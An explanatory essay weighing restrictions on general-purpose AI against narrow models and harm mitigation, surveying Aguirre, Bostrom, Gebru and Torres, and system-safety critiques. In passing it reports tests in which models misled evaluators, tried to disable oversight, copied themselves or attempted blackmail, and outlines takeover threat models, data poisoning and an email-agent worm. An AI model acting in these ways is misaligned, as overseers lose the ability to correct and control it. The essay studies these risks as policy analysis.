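# Restricting General-Purpose AI Research or Investing in Narrow Models and Harm Mitigation

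## What the choice is between

Under proposals to restrict general-purpose AI research, governments and developers would limit work that makes AI more capable across all domains at once. Supporters usually want the money and talent to go instead to models that do one kind of work, stronger institutions around AI, and remedies for the people it harms. Many opponents answer that somebody will build general systems regardless, and that the useful question is which system is less dangerous.

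Two existing systems show the difference in breadth. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules from their chemical make-up. It is very useful to biologists but cannot draft a letter. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a much wider range of uses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model writes software, analyses scientific data, fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests programs by operating a computer. It belongs to a family of models that can also design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes designs that the models produced with reasoning and code, and laboratory tests that found evidence of binding to five target molecules. Specialised protein models supplied the amino-acid sequences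 for the five-target test and picked the candidates for the laboratory, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026).

### General-purpose and narrow

The *International AI Safety Report* defines both kinds of AI. It is a review of the scientific evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes the model, which is the mathematical core, from the system, which is the product around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It remains general-purpose if a company later adapts it to a smaller set of tasks, and any system that contains such a model is also general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,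 Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI strictly, as AI that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess.

Both editions list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose rather than narrow, because researchers can use a model of protein structure for several other purposes, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind, and designing ring-shaped peptides. This fits poorly with the 2026 glossary, which contrasts general-purpose AI with AI specialised for "one specific function or domain", since structural biology is surely a domain.

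It is hard to separate general systems from narrow ones cleanly, because generality comes in degrees and the number of tasks a system performs depends on how one describes them. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks very general if its purpose is described as "social media", though by that standard a basic encryption algorithm should count as even more general. A system looks narrow if its purpose is described as predicting the next fragment of text. The paper therefore proposes counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. A system that is specialised in this sense may still be extremely complex inside, just as a large firm with one product still needs accountants and a sales department.

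*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) instead separates the two kinds of model by how they are built. Developers of a task-specific model start with a stated prediction task and training data that pair each input with the right answer, whereas developers of a general-purpose model have no specific task in mind. Training a general-purpose model for one task later does not change its classification.

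A product can count as specialised when judged by the number of tasks its users can do with it, but as general-purpose when judged by the model it was built on. For example, a shop might build a customer-service chatbot on another company's general model and restrict it to questions about deliveries. Its users can do very few tasks with it, but anyone who gets past the restrictions can still use most of what the underlying model learned.

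The useful definition of a "narrow model" for deciding what to restrict and what to build is a model that developers built for one domain or one kind of task and that can work only there. AlphaFold 3 is narrow in this sense and the delivery chatbot is not. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of closing off the most general systems, defines narrow AI similarly, as excelling in its domain but unable to carry its learning over to others.

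The choice of definition also determines which systems the large evidence reviews examine. Bengio's first edition excludes narrow AI on the grounds that general-purpose AI has advanced fastest and that researchers understand its risks less well. It adds that narrow systems can also do serious damage, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes, harmful treatment recommendations and autonomous weapons. The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose capabilities, and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Neither edition recommends policies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical safety research from a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries, has the same focus and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. These documents contain a good deal of information about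 how general systems fail, but little about whether narrow ones would fail less.

### How developers make a general model

General language models are fairly recent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) recounts that when Google released the language model BERT in 2018, developers had to train it further for each task, and it could not write a coherent paragraph. With OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, users could skip the extra training on many tasks by typing a few examples into the prompt, so the same model served many purposes.

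Such a model is a neural network, made of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Training computation is the number of arithmetical operations the process uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Some proposed legal limits are based on that count. In post-training, developers refine the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset; a large collection of radiological images, for instance, makes the model better at radiology. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones,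 based on human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little or no human involvement.

Distillation is a cheaper way to develop a capable model. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and Clare's edition puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned one of its models on the outputs of another for about $10,000, not counting the student's pre-training, and that other researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger teacher, it does not directly advance the best models, but it spreads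 their abilities quickly, even when the teacher's developer keeps the weights secret.

Until recently, most gains in AI capabilities came from larger training runs. Since January 2025, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, typically by writing out intermediate steps of reasoning. As a result, the size of the original training run is now a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

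As of December 2026, the strongest models are general, and they work as agents. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents OpenAI's latest models, which are meant for professional work, coding and computer use. More than a billion people now use AI; in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that almost a billion used general-purpose systems. Models' abilities have grown even faster. Kaliaperumal reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to resolve real problems in software projects, rose from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 97 per cent in July 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues still listed projects lasting several days among the things general-purpose systems could not do alone. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

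### Three decisions

Arguments about restriction often run together three decisions: what to forbid, what to fund, and what to do if forbidding fails.

Proposals to forbid some AI research usually target capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more rather than to make them safer. For example, developers might train a model to reason in longer chains of steps so that it solves harder mathematics problems. Capabilities and safety research can overlap. When developers first used human feedback to make language models follow instructions, the models became better behaved and much more useful.

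Other proposals would restrict autonomy, the degree to which a system acts to pursue goals without a person approving each step. An assistant that finds a flight and pays for it has more autonomy than one that lists flights and waits. Autonomy and generality can vary separately. A self-driving car is narrow but highly autonomous, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. This leaves room for what *Keep the Future Human* calls tool AI, which its users can control because it lacks the full combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

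Funding can go to harm mitigation as well as to narrow models. Harm mitigation covers measures in the surrounding institutions and infrastructure that make harm from AI less likely or less severe, whatever the model. For example, a hospital can keep its staff able to run essential services by hand when an AI system breaks down. Recourse means that a person affected by an AI system can learn of a decision or injury, contest it, get it corrected and obtain compensation. A tenant whom a screening program wrongly rejects has recourse if the landlord must disclose the program's part in the decision, review the file again and pay for the loss. Bengio and colleagues describe something similar in their list of measures against deceptive synthetic media, which includes procedures for correction and notification as well as legal liability.

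A ban can fail in several ways. For example, a laboratory in a country outside the agreement may train the forbidden system, or a company may distil one from an existing model. People then have to choose which available systems to prefer, which protective technologies to speed up, and how to prepare the institutions that will deal with the consequences. Many of these choices have to be made before anyone knows whether the ban has worked, because hospitals and power companies cannot rebuild their defences in a week.

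The answers can be combined in many ways. A government can fund mitigation without restricting anything, and companies already do something similar. Bengio and colleagues report a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, and up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute for projects that protect societal systems. OpenAI has continued to release stronger general models. Bengio and colleagues judge the known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI as a whole; OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. A legislature could instead cap the training of general models and spend nothing on alternatives or on the people whom existing systems harm. A research council could fund protein models and leave general ones alone. Someone who supports a ban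 can also plan for its failure.

Evidence affects each decision differently. A finding that narrow models could not replace general ones in most medical work would weaken the case for funding narrow models as substitutes, but it would not show that general models are safe enough to build. Proof that a ban would not stop all general-purpose research would count against relying on the ban alone and strengthen the case for mitigation, which is meant to help whichever kind of model is built.

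The decisions affect one another. Moving engineers to one kind of work takes them away from another, and restricting general assistants would probably send some of their customers to specialised products. Defensive spending can also add to the danger it is meant to reduce. Bengio and colleagues give the example of tools that find flaws in software, which owners can use to repair the flaws and attackers can use to break in.

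## The case for limiting general AI to keep it under human control

Many people who want to restrict general AI worry mainly about losing control of it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, makes this argument in *Keep the Future Human*. In the March 2025 version, Aguirre wants governments to stop developers, for now, from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers would build tools instead. Aguirre calls a system with all three properties artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence would outperform even large groups of human experts.

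### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre first argues that general models are less predictable than narrow ones. A chess program can make moves that no human foresees, but it will only play chess. With a general model, developers cannot reliably predict even what kinds of things it will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, and the model picked up many abilities that its trainers had not intended. If such a model only answers questions, a person still decides what to do with a surprising answer, but if it acts on its own, its unexpected actions take effect without that check.

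Money, influence and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to seek them even when its task is as harmless as reducing pollution. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to prevent this in a system advanced enough to deceive its trainers. *Keep the Future Human* also cites tests in which existing models misled evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere.

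Even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous, because people might give it control. A chief executive whose competitors used AI that decided faster and better than any manager would have to use it too, would be unable to follow its reasoning, and would end up approving whatever it recommended. The gap in ability would be far wider with superintelligence. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern would not control the company even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted.

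Aguirre concedes that autonomous AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already manage many highly capable people. But such a system could design better versions of itself, and competition would push its owners to let it. The argument therefore depends on AI moving well beyond the human level soon after reaching it.

### Placing real systems in the scheme

An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines the three properties. Autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, handles tasks its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

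Aguirre's proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Developers could freely train a system that is strong in one property, though before release they might need an approved safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. For a system strong in two, they would also have to register the training and pass independent audits. For a system strong in all three, they would need approval before training, and before release a guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, along with an off-switch that nobody can remove. A separate compute cap would prohibit the largest systems. Below that cap, systems strong in all three could be licensed, but nobody can yet give the required guarantee, so the rules would keep them off the market.

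Applied to four kinds of system, the definitions give these results:

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | If it drives as well as an expert |
| Model that only answers questions | Only if easy to convert into an agent | Yes | GPT-4 no, newer models yes |
| 2026 coding agent | Yes | Yes, through the underlying model | Yes |

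AlphaFold looks like the easy case, although it would have a second property under the *International AI Safety Report*'s broader definition of generality. AlphaFold's subject may matter more than how many of the properties it has. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules, even if it is narrow and passive, because people could misuse it. So a scheme meant to prevent loss of control needs a separate rule for misuse.

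A driverless car has to be autonomous. As *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out, it must avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult anyone, which reduces human oversight. Aguirre would leave such cars to existing vehicle regulation because they are narrow. However, a car that drives as well as an expert has two strong properties under the appendix, not one. Aguirre also notes that reliable driving takes extensive knowledge of the world, so engineers may have to make cars less narrow to make them safer.

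The question-answering model is harder to classify. Aguirre would exempt a capable general model from the toughest liability rules if it is largely incapable of independent action. But developers routinely turn such models into agents, and the definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily convert. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't be converted, and suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning. Without a limit like that, the best chat models probably have all three properties.

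In March 2025 Aguirre listed "advanced coding assistants" as tools, but coding agents no longer fit that category. The agents of late 2026 can carry out day-long tasks on their own, and their models do much besides programming. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a US bill to ban superintelligence. It reports that the bill's sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

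One reply is that developers can choose how much autonomy a system has. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company could make a coding agent wait for approval before each change. Under Aguirre's wording, that limit would help only if users could not easily remove it. On a plain reading, a scheme designed for a future system now puts an everyday product in its most restricted group. Supporters can accept that or raise the thresholds, which would let more autonomous general systems through.

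### What developers would build instead

Aguirre acknowledges that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger. *Keep the Future Human* proposes combining them into systems in which several AI models and ordinary software work together in ways people can follow. In drug research, for example, one model might search the literature and another propose molecules, while conventional software checks them for known toxic structures and a chemist decides which to make. Some parts could be opaque, but none would come close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable, and people would stay involved in its important decisions.

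Splitting a system up this way has drawbacks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts bounded services, which plan, forecast or check while people keep control, with agents that handle perception, memory and action together. When the controlling software and the model can exchange information only through a narrow channel of symbols, the system loses some ability and can break when the format changes slightly. People have long disagreed about whether tools could compete with agents despite this. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will be both more intelligent and more profitable.

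Any remaining autonomy would need a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they publish a component's expected time between failures.

The most ambitious kind of guarantee is a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which needs three things: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. Such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. It could establish that a program stops when it receives a signal, but not that the operator will notice the danger in time to send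 one. In 2025, Aguirre thought such proofs were possible for quite short programs and simple properties, and hoped that AI proof software would extend them to larger programs.

The public part of the plan is an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US government would pay for security features in AI chips, for methods of proving that a system has a working off-switch, and for rewriting existing software so that its security can be verified. It would also invest in AI for science through the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

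A related argument, common on internet forums about AI risk, is that many narrow systems together would deliver most of what people want from AGI, including cures for most diseases, automated production and self-driving cars. Proponents reason that a protein model doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for trying to preserve itself. They usually admit that the collection would be less capable than one self-improving general system, and probably more expensive to build. They also admit that the narrow systems might interact in ways that make them behave like the general agent they were supposed to replace. Aguirre's composite systems run the same risk, so it matters that people can follow what passes between the parts.

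### A safe zone between two thresholds

Mateusz, who wrote the post as part of work at the research group Convergence Analysis, generalises the idea with two thresholds. Combinations of abilities above the lower threshold deliver a large part of the benefits of superintelligence, while those above the higher one also make a system capable of catastrophe. Bounded AI would sit in the "Goldilocks zone" between the two, strong in some abilities and deliberately weak in others.

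A bounded system, unlike a pure tool, may act on its own inside its domain. Mateusz asks how far its effects could reach and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside that domain. For example, an AI laboratory assistant that looks for drugs would need to read papers, design searches and run experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. An independent person would have to approve each experiment. A more playful proposal is to train the scientific model entirely in Sumerian and let a weaker model translate only its medical findings, so that the scientific model could hardly talk to anyone if it escaped.

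It is unclear whether there is a zone in which AI is capable enough to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. Mateusz says that useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones in high-risk domains, including medical research and self-driving cars, and rules out handing AI safety research as a whole to AI because people understand it too poorly to set the bounds. AlphaFold is good evidence that useful systems can lie below the upper threshold. The other evidence is now weaker, since it comes mostly from odd gaps in the abilities of general models from early 2025, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Those gaps were accidents of training, and Mateusz already doubted that they would last. Developers would now have to create such weaknesses on purpose and keep them in place.

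### What waiting would cost

*Keep the Future Human* argues that even if AGI offers something tools cannot, it is better to wait until people can build it safely. Almost everyone would still get the benefits later, whereas there would be no second attempt if people rushed and lost control. Aguirre calls the delay in curing all diseases "a real cost", but thinks medical advances would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse.

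In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. At the current rate, some 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay without the chance of treatment, which weakens the claim that almost everyone would still benefit.

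In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it is built and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

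This compares launching now with never launching, whereas Aguirre wants to wait. In Bostrom's later models, which allow for delay, the best delay is usually a few years at most. A person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety research lowers that risk by about two percentage points in that year. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast and pointless if it progresses very slowly. Much of the disagreement about waiting is over how fast the risk would fall, which nobody knows.

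Even if preventing catastrophe is the only goal, delay may not help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses development to do safety research. The pause stops the risk from new advances in capability, but the risk from existing systems continues. Total risk falls only if the research reduces the risk of later development by more than the longer exposure to existing systems adds. The laboratory may also have more computing power when it resumes, so development may not continue along the same path.

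Aguirre and Bostrom also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because he assumes safety research goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. Aguirre thinks this is dangerous because there would be enormous pressure to use a finished system, and someone may leak or steal it. The faster safety progress is an assumption in Bostrom's model rather than a finding, and it is useful only if the developers hold the system back.

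Bostrom accepts that a big medical breakthrough, perhaps from specialised AI, would justify delaying AGI for much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for AGI with about the same risk of death they now face in less than ten. But he expects clinical trials to hold up most such gains.

All of these calculations count only people already alive. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that they leave out future generations, as well as the many people who would refuse to gamble everyone's life for a chance at a very long one. Haggstrom would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took that gamble. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that the perspective was partial and not one to endorse all things considered. Aguirre's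 argument for waiting is much stronger if future generations count fully, because extinction is then vastly worse than a few decades' delay. If only people now alive count, the argument depends on either steady progress in safety or tools that keep those people alive in the meantime.

### Prohibition before the next warning

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a simpler rule, a ban on superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) called on governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A month earlier, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026, written with Miotti) described some of the signs that worry the group. OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework.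 The Financial Times then reported that the company had dismantled the team that assesses such ratings. If the report is right, this is good evidence against relying on companies to police themselves, but weaker evidence about how close superintelligence is.

The case for acting early is that governments cannot easily reverse a mistake. Aguirre makes the same point about systems that have already spread. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would put all frontier development in a single international body, but expects it to need more political will. However, Bostrom warns that if governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, people may refuse to pause again when it matters.

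*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators had taken up the idea, with bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers backed Alex Sobel's proposal, and that the British government replied that a ban was not the right approach. World leaders at the United Nations called that month for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions.

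### What the argument assumes about loss of control

Expecting AI to take control from people requires accepting several claims together. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, in which people have strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith also claims that it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do. The argument must also show that people would lose power, because an AI system could gain power without people losing theirs. Bales examines that step separately in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly taking it for granted that AI systems will seek and acquire power.

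Some critics reject the last step of this argument. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate or avoid one another, and that even a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or exterminate people. This is plausible if people and the AGI can each hurt or help the other. The fern in Aguirre's analogy can do neither, so the disagreement is about how large the gap in ability between people and AI would become. Aguirre says that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

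Others doubt that anyone can reason about such systems in advance. One sceptic, Fearon, asks how people can define something that they cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real danger. The analogy shows that an unfamiliar threat can be real, but it does not show that these systems are a real threat.

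Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is sceptical for a different reason. Haggstrom quotes him as saying that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how hard it is to predict its behaviour from first principles. Haggstrom answers that Amodei should explain what in the experience of building AI makes the dire predictions likely to fail. But Amodei does not think AI is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Yoshua Bengio's of 20 per cent. Both estimates may include disasters other than loss of control.

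Critics of the argument that AI will take over mostly do not address Aguirre's other route to losing control, in which people hand it over because competition leaves them little choice. This route does not require AI to have hostile goals or to deceive anyone. Anyone who rejects it would have to believe that companies and armies will keep people in charge of important decisions even when their rivals move faster by leaving people out.

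## The case for systems built to a stated purpose

Another argument against general-purpose AI does not depend on predicting catastrophe. Before engineers can call a product safe, they need a specification that states what the product is for and the conditions in which it should work. The maker of a lift, for example, states how much weight it can carry, and an inspector can test it with that weight. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do any task in any setting. Testers therefore have nothing to compare its behaviour with, and no range of conditions in which they know it is safe.

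The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made this argument in a 2024 paper about the pursuit of AGI. They say in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that standard engineering principles work for evaluating systems with specific applications, but that nobody can properly test undefined systems for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them as saying that the pursuit of AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

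One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru and Torres add that general models need datasets too large for their builders to understand. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images that developers used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

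The fact that a system is unscoped does not show that it is unsafe. If nobody can test a system properly, nobody knows whether it is safe. The difference between a system not known to be safe and one known to be dangerous matters less in medicine or aviation, where the maker normally has to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it.

The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* reports that Gebru wants developers to build "well-scoped, well-defined systems." In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she also argues that the fashion for one giant model holds back cheaper approaches and results in worse tools. Globaia gives the example of Lesan AI, which makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models of the time did poorly in those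 languages.

Gebru and Torres also trace the goal of AGI to the eugenics movement, through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Brennan questions whether that label explains anything in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on the history.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, has made a simpler version of this case to the public. Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* quotes a New York Times article in which Marcus cites studies of generative AI deceiving its operators and attempting blackmail. Marcus says that AlphaFold and Waymo's driverless cars "won't misbehave that way" because they operate within much narrower limits. This is convincing about blackmail, but narrow systems can still cause other harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

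In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in September, arguing that AI companies are already causing harm and have no serious plan for the risks. He also said that extinction was not much of a worry. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

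### General intelligence as a research goal

Without a clear purpose, researchers also find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose bad goals. They think the pursuit of AGI makes each trap worse, though all six also exist in other AI research.

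One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a different test, at least $100 billion in profits. Both definitions treat economic value as what matters. That is a political choice, and presenting such choices as purely technical is another trap. Money and luck can then determine which goals researchers adopt. For example, researchers compete for the top score on popular tests even when those tests poorly predict how a model performs in real use.

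Vague goals are bad for experiments too. If researchers say a model has "imagination" without saying what would count against the claim, no result can prove them wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that the people AI affects, and experts from other fields, have too little say in what researchers try to build. The cost of computing power shuts out even leading universities.

The trap closest to Gebru and Torres's argument is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The name comes from technical debt, a programming term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality, including the number of tasks a system can do and how well it handles data it has not seen before. A system can improve in one sense and not in another, so a claim that it has become "more general"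 is hard to test.

They recommend stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods, and including more communities and disciplines in choosing those goals. They suggest, for instance, dividing computing power more evenly among different kinds of AI research. They also consider the reply that researchers only need a better definition of AGI, perhaps with levels like those for driving automation. They admit that this might work, but they think that a single goal for the whole field conflicts with pursuing many, and that the term "AGI" attracts too much hype.

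This is a good case for changing what researchers aim at, but a weak one for restricting general models. A company could stop using the word AGI and keep training the same models. Supporting many approaches would also protect some general-purpose research. The paper's example of a good idea that the field wrongly neglected is deep learning, the method behind today's general models.

### Security, engineering and the division of labour

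*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* takes the argument from research goals to products, and gives four reasons to prefer specialised systems.

The first is security. Attackers can "poison" a model by slipping false examples into its training data, and developers usually defend against this by discarding examples that look unusual. In a model with more adjustable weights, genuine examples can differ from one another in more ways, so the false ones stand out less. Personal data is also harder to protect in larger models, because the main method of hiding it adds random noise to every weight. General models learn from huge, mixed collections of web pages, where sensitive or malicious material is hard to find. However, many of these problems come from a model's size rather than its purpose. According to the same paper, a system that only recommends content may have trillions of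 weights, and it would have many of the same weaknesses.

The engineering argument is better. Programmers divide complex software into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test or replace one without touching the rest. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does so little that cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all modern software relies on it. Defining a module's job also makes clear which permissions it needs. For example, a model that sorts documents does not need access to a webcam or the internet, and without that access, an attacker who takes over the model can do less damage. Restrictions like these are not enough if the rest of the system acts on the module's output without checking it. If an email program automatically sends the replies that a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to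 spread a spam worm.

The paper's economic argument starts from Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into 18 operations made the workers far more productive. It also uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which even a country that is worse at making everything can gain by specialising in what it does relatively best. The analogy with AI is loose because Ricardo's countries had a limited number of workers to divide between wine and cloth, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a general model as the available chips allow.

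The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that specialised occupations hold a society together, partly because they form professional bodies that settle disputes and set standards. Software has similar bodies, such as the World Wide Web Consortium. The paper uses company towns, where one employer also ran the housing, shops and schools, as a warning about the alternative to specialisation. These employers could not provide everything they had promised, and the benefits went mainly to white-collar staff.

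Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, favours general learning because it shows that learning unrelated subjects together can beat learning each one separately. Suppose someone measures three or more unrelated quantities once each, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, but a joint method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The method multiplies every measurement by 1 − (*p* − 2)/*S*, where *p* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. With measurements of 2, 1 and 2, *S* is 9, so each estimate shrinks by a ninth.

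*A Case for Specialisation* replies that this ignores the cost of computation and assumes that the data are safe to use. Pooled data are easier to poison, and combining them can reveal who people are. The result is also about total error, so a joint method can still do worse on one particular quantity, which matters a great deal if that quantity is the right dose of a drug.

### Safety depends on the setting

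Engineers have dealt with hazardous software for decades through a discipline called system safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, applies it to AI. In this approach, hazards come from interactions among a model, the software around it, its users, their working rules and their surroundings. Calling a model safe therefore means little without specifying who will use it and where.

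Dobbe distinguishes safety from reliability, which a tester can measure in the model alone. A very reliable facial recognition system can do serious harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. By contrast, flying remains safe even though weather models sometimes give airlines wrong forecasts, because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

System safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent in a particular setting, then work out what each component must do to prevent it. Developers of general models instead start with a finished model and add filters and further training to improve its outputs, without knowing all the settings where customers will use it. Dobbe connects this with the "curse of flexibility", an idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits what an engineer can build, but programmers can always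 add another function to software, until nobody understands what it should or should not do. When companies build products on another firm's general model, the model's programmers are even further from the people who know the setting.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler models would be better in many safety-critical settings. The first part of the argument doesn't establish this, because narrow models such as facial recognition can't be safe in isolation either. The weather example suggests that a well-designed setting could make up for the faults of a general model. The case for simpler models depends on the curse of flexibility, since people can't easily plan for failures they don't understand.

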